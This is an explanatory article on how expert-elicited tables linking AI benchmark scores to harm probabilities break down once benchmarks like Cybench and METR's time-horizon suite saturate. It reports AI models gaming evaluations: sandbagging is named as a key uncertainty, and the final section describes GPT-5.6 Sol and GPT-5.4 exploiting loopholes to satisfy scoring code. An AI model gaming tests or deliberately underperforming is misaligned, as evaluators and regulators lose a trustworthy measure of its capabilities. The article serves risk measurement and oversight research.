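# What happens to elicited harm probabilities when AI benchmarks saturate

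## How a benchmark score becomes a probability of harm, and where the link can break

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score many AI systems in the same way. The headline score is usually the share of tasks a system solves, as *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of one such benchmark, describes. These scores rank systems, but they don't measure how much harm a system with a given score could help someone cause, which regulators and AI companies also want to know.

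In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a method for using expert estimates to convert a benchmark score into a probability of harm. They show an expert a benchmark task, ask how likely a harmful event would be if an attacker had a model that could solve it, and record the answer beside the score. The resulting score-to-harm table lists one expert estimate for each score level, so anyone who tests a new model can look up the estimate for its score.

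### The chain from attacker to damage

The table is an input to a risk model, which breaks a feared outcome into a sequence of steps and puts a number on each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses four factors for deliberate misuse: how many actors attempt this type of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. The chance of success breaks down further, because an attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into the target's systems and then running malicious code there. If every step is necessary, the chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

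An invented example shows how much a single step can matter. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, a success costs the victim $1 million, and an attempt has three steps with chances of success of 50%, 40% and 20%. An attempt then succeeds 4% of the time, and the expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.04 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of the last step from 20% to 35%, an attempt succeeds 7% of the time and the expected damage rises to $35 million a year, an increase that depends entirely on the 35% figure.

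Ideally, analysts would get that figure by counting. They can partly do this for attacks without AI, using historical base rates and incident reports, but they mostly can't do it for the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues judge reports of AI-related incidents too scarce for statistical work, and old incidents are a poor guide to new models. Experiments that compare people working with and without an AI model are expensive, and their results go out of date with the model. No one has a theory for calculating risk directly from capability.

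The SaferAI team therefore turned to elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts, which the nuclear industry has long used where accident data are scarce. Under the protocol the team follows, experts make estimates alone, discuss them and revise them, and the organisers then combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. One risk model can take a specialist up to a month of part-time work, so anyone who maintains a table of these estimates has a good reason to keep using old ones.

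It is harder to establish whether the answers are right. In one check, Murray and colleagues replaced three of twelve estimates with false ones before sending them to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and the estimates concerned attacks without AI, which can be judged partly from past attacks.

### A table with three rows

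A benchmark score used this way is an indicator, meaning a measurement that gives indirect evidence about a quantity in the risk model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the group's earlier pilot, already distinguished between indicating risk and measuring it. In the full method, experts suppose that a particular task is the hardest one a model can solve. This means the model succeeds on that task more than nine times in ten, also succeeds on easier tasks, and mostly fails on harder ones. Each task or score level for which experts give an estimate is called an anchor and makes one row of the table.

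Murray and colleagues aim for about five anchors per quantity. The invented table below has three and covers the last step of the example above, where the chance without AI was 20%.

| Anchor: hardest task the model solves reliably | Benchmark score | Experts' estimate that the attack step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A task that takes a skilled person ten minutes | 40% | 22% |
| A task that takes a skilled person one hour | 75% | 27% |
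| A task that takes a skilled person eight hours, the hardest in the benchmark | 100% | 35% |

A model that scores between two rows gets a value between the two estimates. This works only if the tasks have a single order of difficulty, so that a model that solves one task also solves every easier one. Murray and colleagues assume this for simplicity. But a model that fails some ten-minute tasks and solves some eight-hour ones could also score 75%, and the experts gave no estimate for such a model.

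The last row is at the benchmark's ceiling, the highest level of skill it can measure. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them.

Nothing in the middle column is a probability of harm. A score of 75% is a share of tasks, whereas the experts' 27% is a judgement about the world. People do confuse the two. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail proportions. Some benchmark authors present these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, but Yu and colleagues would rather call them "observed frequencies" or "empirical rates".

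An example from Yu and colleagues shows how far a benchmark score can be from a measure of harm. One model failed on 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright-related prompts. To estimate what such failures might cost a medium-sized platform, they multiply that rate by the share of real queries that resemble the test prompts (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and average damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $10,000 a year, which they offer only as an order of magnitude. Four of the five factors come from outside the benchmark. In a score-to-harm table, experts have to supply the equivalent of those four by judgement.

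### The formula behind the table

For each score the table gives a conditional probability, P(H | S). It is an average:

P(H | S) = E[ P(H | θ, z) | S ] = Σ P(H | θ, z) × P(θ, z | S)

H is the harmful event, here the success of the attack step, and S is the benchmark score. The vertical bar means "given". θ (theta) is the latent capability, the underlying skill that the score is meant to reflect but that nobody observes directly. The letter z stands for the model's other abilities that are relevant to the harm but that the benchmark doesn't test. For a coding benchmark, z might include the ability to persuade an employee to reveal a password.

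P(H | θ, z) is the chance of harm when an attacker has a model with skill θ and other capabilities z. P(θ, z | S) is the chance that a model with score S has that combination. To get the average, E, we multiply these two probabilities for each combination of θ and z and add up the results, as Σ indicates. The formula assumes that the score has no further bearing on harm once θ and z are known. That seems safe, since an attacker uses the model and gets nothing from its score.

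Experts do this averaging in their heads. Murray and colleagues encourage them to infer a model's broader capabilities from its ability to solve the task, so every row contains a guess about z based on the models the experts have seen.

The weights P(θ, z | S) can change while every number in the table stays the same. This happens in three ways.

A score S of 75% places the model's skill θ within a fairly narrow band, but a score of 100% is censored, meaning it shows only that θ is at least as high as the hardest task requires. Suppose the experts thought that nine in ten models with a full score would only just reach the ceiling, with a 32% chance of harm, and that one in ten would be far above it, with a 62% chance. Their average would be 0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 62% = 35%, the figure in the table. Two years later, half of the models with a full score may be far above the ceiling. The correct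 average would then be 47%, but the table would still give 35%.

Scores can also rise for reasons other than θ. Developers may train a model on data that contain the test items, or tune it to the format of the test. A given score then tends to reflect lower skill, so the table overstates the harm. Much of this is an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that an indicator loses its meaning once people aim at it. The table can also understate the harm, because testers may fail to draw out what a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that the possibility of sandbagging, if they modelled it explicitly, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty, because sandbagging would lower the estimates in all their risk models at once.

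Lastly, z can change while S does not. Two models could both score 75% on the coding benchmark when only one of them can also hold a convincing phone conversation in someone else's voice. If the experts had in mind models without this ability, their 27% is too low for the model that has it. This can happen even if no benchmark items have leaked and scores still have plenty of room to rise.

The three breaks differ in how easily a table's owner can notice them. A score close to 100% is obvious. Inflated scores can be detected by writing new tasks of the same difficulty and finding that the model does worse on them. A change in z doesn't show up in the benchmark results, so only some other test or an incident can reveal it.

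P(H | θ, z) can also change over time, even if the weights don't. The same model in the same hands becomes less dangerous when companies fix the weaknesses it exploited, and more dangerous when criminals learn to use it routinely. A table of these probabilities can therefore become wrong even if the benchmark is sound and its scores are accurate. Murray and colleagues, who model risk over the next twelve months, ask experts which defensive measures would still work against a more capable model, but the experts can answer only for the defences they know. The team also points out that AI capability and recorded attacks are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to any one level of capability.

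### How often benchmarks saturate

Murray and colleagues accept a benchmark as an indicator only if the best models score well below the maximum at the time of selection. The best evidence so far on how long that condition is likely to last comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. The paper recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, including age, number of test items, language, answer format, who wrote the items, and whether the test data were public.

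They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. They convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92.

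By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. This count should be read with some caution. The index captures only the first part of the definition, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling, whatever that score is. LiveBench, whose maintainers update it regularly, gets an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues read as stagnation. The count also depends on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. With all 500 items counted, the MATH-500 scores would give an index of about 0.14, which falls in their "low" band. When they used the full number of items for every benchmark, the ranking hardly changed but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same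 band, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the count.

Stagnation and saturation affect a score-to-harm table differently. If five models are stuck at 79%, a later model can still reach the table's upper rows, but if all five are at 99%, those rows are already used up. A table can also fail before the benchmark saturates. If one model scores 100% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 80%, the index is about 0.004, yet the best model's score is already censored.

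Older benchmarks were more often saturated, though the trend is weak. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. The first figure is perhaps more useful to the owner of a table, because it shows that choosing a recent benchmark gives little protection against saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects, with larger tests saturating less. A larger test can separate models whose scores lie closer together, but it raises the ceiling only if some of the extra items are harder.

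Keeping the test data hidden made no measurable difference to saturation, while expert-written benchmarks saturated less than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that hiding the data stops a model from memorising answers, but developers can still optimise for a type of question once they know its general character. They also suggest that experts tend to write more varied and deliberately difficult items, on which superficial patterns help less. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from hiding the data. Crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average than expert-written ones, so part of the apparent advantage of expert writing may come from age.

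Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented defects, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data. These were more often saturated, though they too were older. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a capability question is settled. A model that scores 98% on such a benchmark may be well below the highest anchor or far above it, and the table gives the same probability in both cases.

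## Cybench and the cyber risk tables: what the top row means once models reach it

The invented table above has a real counterpart. Twice in 2025, SaferAI asked security experts how much an AI model would help attackers if it could solve particular tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. The best models at the time solved little more than half of the tasks. By April 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models had solved every Cybench task the company ran. SaferAI's estimates therefore show what happens to a table's top row once models reach it.

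The puzzles are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or file to find a hidden string of text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, from a few minutes to about a day. SaferAI measured difficulty by this time, because models rarely solve a slow task while failing the quicker ones.

### Five tasks and five experts

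In the pilot, published in March 2025, Murray and colleagues looked at one step of one attack. A criminal group has used targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company's systems and now tries to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had already put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts then saw five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the chance of success for a group with access to a language model, "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

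The two-hour online workshop allowed fifteen minutes per task: seven and a half to read and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The team invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two couldn't attend, two left halfway through, and the team discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The table below averages the final estimates of the five experts who appear in the published data for every task.

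| Cybench task | Fastest human team | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues report ranges instead of these averages. They give 30–35% for the models of that time, which reliably solved only tasks that had taken human teams about half an hour or less, and 40–65% for a model that saturates Cybench.

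None of the five experts gave the 58% in the last row as their own estimate. The three in group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, and both members of group B said 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, which a model that solves hard puzzles would supply. Group B replied that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware work involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The two groups disagreed about z, the abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, so more Cybench scores could not have resolved their disagreement.

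The average estimate did not rise between the 42-minute task and the 123-minute one, which one expert considered more tedious than creative. It then rose by 13 points over the next doubling of solving time, and by another 10 points over less than half a doubling. Some of this rise may be an artefact, since participants said that seeing the tasks in rising order made them inclined to raise each answer. Still, the estimates climb fastest at the end of the table, so misjudging how far a model is beyond the last row could cause a large error in the estimated risk.

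### Nine risk models and two kinds of expert

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach in December to nine complete risk models, from invoice fraud by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state. They looked at 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two. They used Cybench for the attack steps that call for cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers, for the steps that involve breaking into working systems. They excluded most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on another AI model to grade the answers.

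The team also applied its rule that a benchmark must be unsaturated, so that the table can cover capabilities beyond any yet observed. Both benchmarks met this rule easily, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic gave it, and OpenAI's o3 had found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. But the rule applies when analysts choose a benchmark, and the benchmark can still saturate later.

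The team approached 43 security experts, and nine gave estimates for one risk model, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. There were ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert gave about fifty estimates. For the other eight risk models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In all nine risk models, the team set the leak term, which is the probability of routes to harm that the model doesn't list, to zero.

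The study reports results for a "state of the art" setting, which uses the row that matches the best scores of October 2025, and a "saturated" setting, which uses the top row.

Murray and colleagues had to improvise to match real models to rows in the tables. Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench tasks. They assumed it would have failed the tasks Anthropic didn't run, divided by the 42 tasks in Cybench's online repository, and treated the model as if it could solve the easiest 48%. The next row down was for an 11-minute task in the human table and a 43-minute task in the simulated table, which has more rows. BountyBench was harder to handle because o3 had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in order of difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, so they credited o3 with tasks 1 to 14, whose ranks add up to 105. This put o3 in the row for task 14, although it had solved task 41 and failed most of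 the easier ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and o3's results also show how poorly a single order of difficulty can fit a real model.

### What the study found at saturation

In seven of the nine risk models, expected annual damage was higher with state-of-the-art AI than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who argued that current tools would hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same.

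Estimates of total risk rose well above the state-of-the-art level at saturation. The human estimates also became heavier-tailed as capability increased, with extreme outcomes taking up more of the distribution. A few very bad possibilities pulled their average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. One would hope for this pattern from careful people asked about models that don't exist yet. The simulated experts didn't show it, and were least uncertain about state-of-the-art models.

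On the one risk model that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because a risk model multiplies its factors, these gaps compound, and the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

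The gap in total risk widened with the difficulty of the task, so it matters most for the top row. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues attribute it to the simulated experts' stated doubts that a model which saturates a benchmark made up entirely of puzzles would be of much practical use. Group B made the same argument in the pilot. The human experts' estimates may instead be too high, since they saw all the task descriptions at once and could easily make each estimate higher than the last. But eight of the nine saturated results come from simulated experts alone, and Murray and colleagues accept that these may be systematically too low.

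### Cybench reaches its ceiling

Models soon reached the table's upper rows. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out around the time of the December study, solved 89% of the Cybench tasks on the first attempt. The figure is from *Section 3*, a set of independent notes on the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 followed about two months after Opus 4.5, in February 2026. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the new model had saturated Anthropic's cyber risk evaluations.

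Whether Cybench also became saturated in February depends on how many attempts a model gets at each task. *Section 3* gives both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, a score of 100% on the first attempt. According to the website AI World, Opus 4.6 reached about 100% only with thirty attempts at each task, and Mythos Preview was the first to do so with one. The difference matters for a score-to-harm table because the experts had in mind a model that succeeds more than nine times in ten.

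According to AI World, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 described Cybench as saturated and no longer useful for tracking progress. The later card for Mythos Preview, as quoted in the blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), calls the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The post also gives scores on CyberGym, a larger benchmark in which models have to reproduce 1,507 real vulnerabilities.

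| Model | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 12.5% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | about 20% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% |

The Cybench column gives only a rough trend, because testers used different subsets of tasks and different set-ups. In the last two rows, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same Cybench score, and therefore the same row in SaferAI's table, but their CyberGym scores differ by 16 points. CyberGym was among the 24 benchmarks that SaferAI considered, so a test with more headroom was available when the team chose Cybench. However, no expert in these studies estimated what a CyberGym score of 83% would mean for an attacker.

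Cybench is still useful for measuring weaker models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of the coding model CWM, found that CWM and its peers solved between 17% and 27% of the tasks when given ten attempts at each. A table's lower rows can therefore remain in use for years after frontier models have passed the top one. The report also warns that Cybench's difficulty labels don't always match how hard the tasks are for AI models.

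BountyBench is not saturated, but it is of little help to whoever maintains a risk table if nobody runs current models on it. The 12.5% in the December study came from o3, and the public leaderboard had no results for newer models when the study appeared. The team thought this probably led it to underestimate how much the best models of the time could add to the risk.

### The model that the top row describes

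For every row of the table, SaferAI told the experts to suppose that the model mostly fails on anything harder. This works in the middle of the table, where a tester can check that the model fails on harder tasks. In the top row, where the benchmark is saturated, the assumption fixes the model's skill θ at c, the level that the last task requires, so the experts estimated P(H | θ = c). But a full score shows only that the model's skill is at least c, so the user of the table needs P(H | θ ≥ c).

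The two would be close if hardly any models went far beyond c. That assumption may have seemed harmless in 2025, when no model was near the top of the table, but it becomes less plausible with every release after saturation.

For Cybench the mismatch is larger, because SaferAI's tables leave out the benchmark's hardest task. The pilot stopped at Frog WAF because the four tasks that take longer to solve had less to do with malware. In the December study, the top row is Randsubware, which ranks 38th of 42 tasks from easiest to hardest. On a strict reading, the "saturated" row describes a model that mostly fails the four hardest tasks, and the tables have no row for a model that solves every task.

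The team's rule for untested tasks can place a model below the top row, "saturated", even if it solves every task it is given. Anthropic ran 35 of the 42 tasks. If we count the other seven as failures, as the team did for Sonnet 4.5, a perfect result becomes 35 out of 42, which falls in the row below the top one in both the human and the simulated tables. Other methods in the same paper avoid this odd result by using success rates among the hard tasks.

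The software behind the risk models has the same gap. It represents each benchmark as a list of states, one for each task in the table, and the analyst assigns a probability to each state. An analyst who is unsure about a model can spread the probability over several tasks. But no state stands for "beyond the hardest task", so all the probability for a very capable model ends up on the last one. The method paper allows users to extrapolate past the hardest task, but they would need to know how far past it the model is, and they can't work that out from a score of 100%.

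The figure in the top row is therefore best read as a minimum. This holds only if the experts' estimate was right for a model at the benchmark's ceiling, more skill never makes an attack less likely to succeed, and defences stay the same.

### Censored data and the missing tail

A full score is a censored measurement, like a reading of 150 kg on a bathroom scale that goes no higher. The scale shows 150 kg both for someone who weighs 150 kg and for someone who weighs 190 kg. Recording 150 kg for both underestimates their average weight, and the error grows if heavier people use the scale.

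Suppose, for illustration, that the hardest task in a benchmark takes a skilled person eight hours, and that an attack step succeeds 50% of the time when the attacker has a model that can just manage that task. Each doubling of the task length a model can handle adds 5 percentage points. A model that can handle 64-hour tasks is three doublings above eight hours, so the true chance of success is 65%. But both models score 100% on the benchmark, so the table gives 50% for both.

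A user who knows only that a model scored 100% should average the probability of harm over the models that could have produced this score. If they are spread evenly between zero and three doublings beyond the ceiling, the average is 50% plus 5 percentage points for each of 1.5 doublings, or 57.5%. That average will keep changing as the best models improve.

| How far the best models are beyond the ceiling | Longest task they can handle | Chance of success with the best model | Average over all models that score 100% |
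|---|---|---|---|
| 0 doublings | 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 3 doublings | 64 hours | 65% | 57.5% |
| 6 doublings | 512 hours | 80% | 65% |

In this example, the correct value for the top row rises from 50% to 65% because the row now covers a different set of models. The experts made no mistake, and the benchmark and the attackers stayed the same. The lower rows don't change for this reason, since a model that improves moves to a higher row.

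Could a statistical method recover the missing skill from the scores? The usual tool is censored regression, also known as a Tobit model after the economist James Tobin. Suppose that skill follows a trend over time, θ = a + bt + e, where t is a model's release date and e is a random deviation from the trend. In the standard version, e has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each model below the ceiling, the fit uses the probability density of its measured skill. For each model at the ceiling, it uses only the probability of being somewhere above:

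P(θ ≥ c) = 1 − Φ((c − a − bt) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is better than recording every saturated model's skill as exactly c, which would make the trend appear to flatten. But the scores contain no information about how skill is distributed above c, so the shape there comes from assuming a normal distribution.

The choice matters even in a simple case. Suppose the average skill of a group of models is one standard deviation below the ceiling, and one standard deviation equals two doublings. If skill is normally distributed, about 16% of the models lie above the ceiling, by 1.05 doublings on average, and their average chance of success is about 55%. If that 16% is instead spread evenly over the first six doublings above the ceiling, and the distribution below it stays the same, their average chance of success is 65%. Both distributions give the same probability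 to every observable score, so more Cybench results would never show which is right.

Even with a perfect estimate of skill, someone still has to estimate how harm increases beyond the last anchor. The example's 5 points per doubling is an invented figure, and the pilot found little agreement on the real one. From the 123-minute task to the 244-minute task, almost exactly one doubling, group A's average rose by 19 points and group B's by 3. If we extend these slopes from the last row for three more doublings, group B's estimate reaches 47% and group A's passes 100%. The curve must therefore flatten at some point, but the experts weren't asked where.

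Once a benchmark saturates, new evidence about a model's skill has to come from something other than its score, such as transcripts of how it solved the tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used earlier models as reference points and tried to predict a new model's performance on harder tasks from its transcripts on easy ones. It found that transcripts of correctly solved tasks still contain information about capability that the score no longer provides. This could help estimate how far a model's capability exceeds the benchmark's ceiling without building a new benchmark, though the owner of a risk table would still need experts to estimate the probability of harm at that level.

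Harder tests are the more direct route. These include CyberGym and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Such a test requires the attacker to link many actions together, which comes closer to what group B found missing in puzzles. It would help with z as well as θ.

### The replies from SaferAI

Murray and colleagues call the results of the December study illustrative, say that nobody should treat them as a forecast, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the figures can still be used for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first.

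This addresses much of the criticism of the 58% or the 40–65%, but saturation also affects relative comparisons. A regulator who uses the Cybench part of the table to compare the danger of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 will find no difference, as with any two models at the ceiling. Comparisons between attack scenarios are more reliable because the regulator can use the same model in each one. They could still be wrong if extra skill matters more for espionage, say, than for phishing.

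They also reply that they built the tables to cover future models. A trial that compares attackers with and without AI can measure only existing systems, whereas an expert can consider a model that nobody has built. This is an advantage. When Opus 4.5 reached 89%, the tables already had rows for such a model, and a company could have consulted them on the day of the release.

However, the hardest task in the tables determined how far ahead they could be used. The risk models cover the next twelve months, but the best AI models reached the top of Cybench two to four months after the December study appeared. Murray and colleagues expect to update, retire and replace their risk models as cybercrime changes, and each replacement takes experts weeks or months of work.

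## METR's time horizon: an open-ended scale that ran out of tasks

A Cybench score can't go above 100%, so SaferAI's tables couldn't be extended indefinitely. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a scale with no maximum, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. A score-to-harm table based on hours could, in principle, always have another row.

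METR proposed this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Experts may also find it easier to picture a model that can do a day's programming than one that scores 75%. METR doesn't assign probabilities of harm to time horizons, but it does use them to judge risk. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model a low-risk improvement with regard to automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. METR based this partly on a time horizon of about 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

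### From human working times to a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

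A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls in an S shape from nearly 100% success on short tasks to nearly 0% on long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 4 hours and b is 0.7, the model has about an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is about one hour.

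AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 4-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 4 hours. The model's chance of success also varies among 4-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is therefore only a rough measure of difficulty for a model, and two models with the same horizon may be able to do different things.

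### How the ceiling came back

The formula lets h grow without limit, but METR can locate the 50% crossing only if it has tasks on both sides of it. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs hard tasks that a model fails to solve before it can put an upper limit on the model's ability. If a model solves every task, increasing h always improves the curve's fit, and the result is censored, like a full score on Cybench. The estimate becomes unreliable well before that, because a few failures on long tasks don't locate the crossing precisely.

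Tasks were scarce even in the middle of the range. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 that took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of 2025's leading models. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31.

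The additional tasks were soon nearly saturated too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. She attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark and adds that the human completion times for long tasks were often guesses. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also calls the expanded suite nearly saturated and says that METR will have to design longer tasks.

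The effect on a table could be large. In the previous section's invented example, an attack step succeeded 50% of the time with a model that could handle eight-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length added 5 percentage points. If we treat those task lengths as 50% horizons, the interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a success rate between 47% and 65%.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Despite the words "at least", METR did not establish that the horizon exceeds 16 hours, because the interval extends well below that. It established only that its best estimate lay in the range where the suite no longer measures well. Still, the widening intervals gave users more warning than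 a score of 100% would have.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs with cheating

A month later, METR ran into a problem that longer tasks would not have solved. OpenAI had given it access to a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, for example to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work.

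METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depends on how it counts these runs. Suppose a model makes ten runs on eight-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs with cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards those runs. The horizon is then below eight hours, above eight hours, or exactly eight hours. R&D World reports the three values for Sol:

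| Runs with cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | Assumption behind the count |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | The model could not have completed the task honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) | The honest runs on a task show how the other runs would have gone without cheating |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Finding a loophole is as good a sign of skill as completing the task |

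All three assumptions are doubtful. If the model took shortcuts on tasks it could have completed honestly, 11.3 hours is too low. Counting every shortcut as a success probably gives too high a value, because a loophole in a week-long task may take minutes to find. It also puts the horizon far beyond the range the suite can measure reliably. Discarding the runs makes the model look better than it is if it cheats mostly when the honest route is too hard. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, METR also had to throw away data from some of its most informative tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

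METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The values also depend on how much cheating METR detects, because undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and human reviewers decide how to score them.

Sol was not the first model whose result depended on the rule. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item that deserves some caution, reports that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits counted. By those figures, counting exploits multiplied GPT-5.4's horizon by about 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

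Sol's three values correspond to chances of about 52%, 66% and at least 75% on the invented curve of 5 points per doubling. The best rule for a table depends partly on the harm. A criminal who needs working malware gains nothing from code that only fools a scoring program. But if the harm is a model evading its operators' restrictions, skill at finding loopholes is part of the danger.

### The same model with different hours

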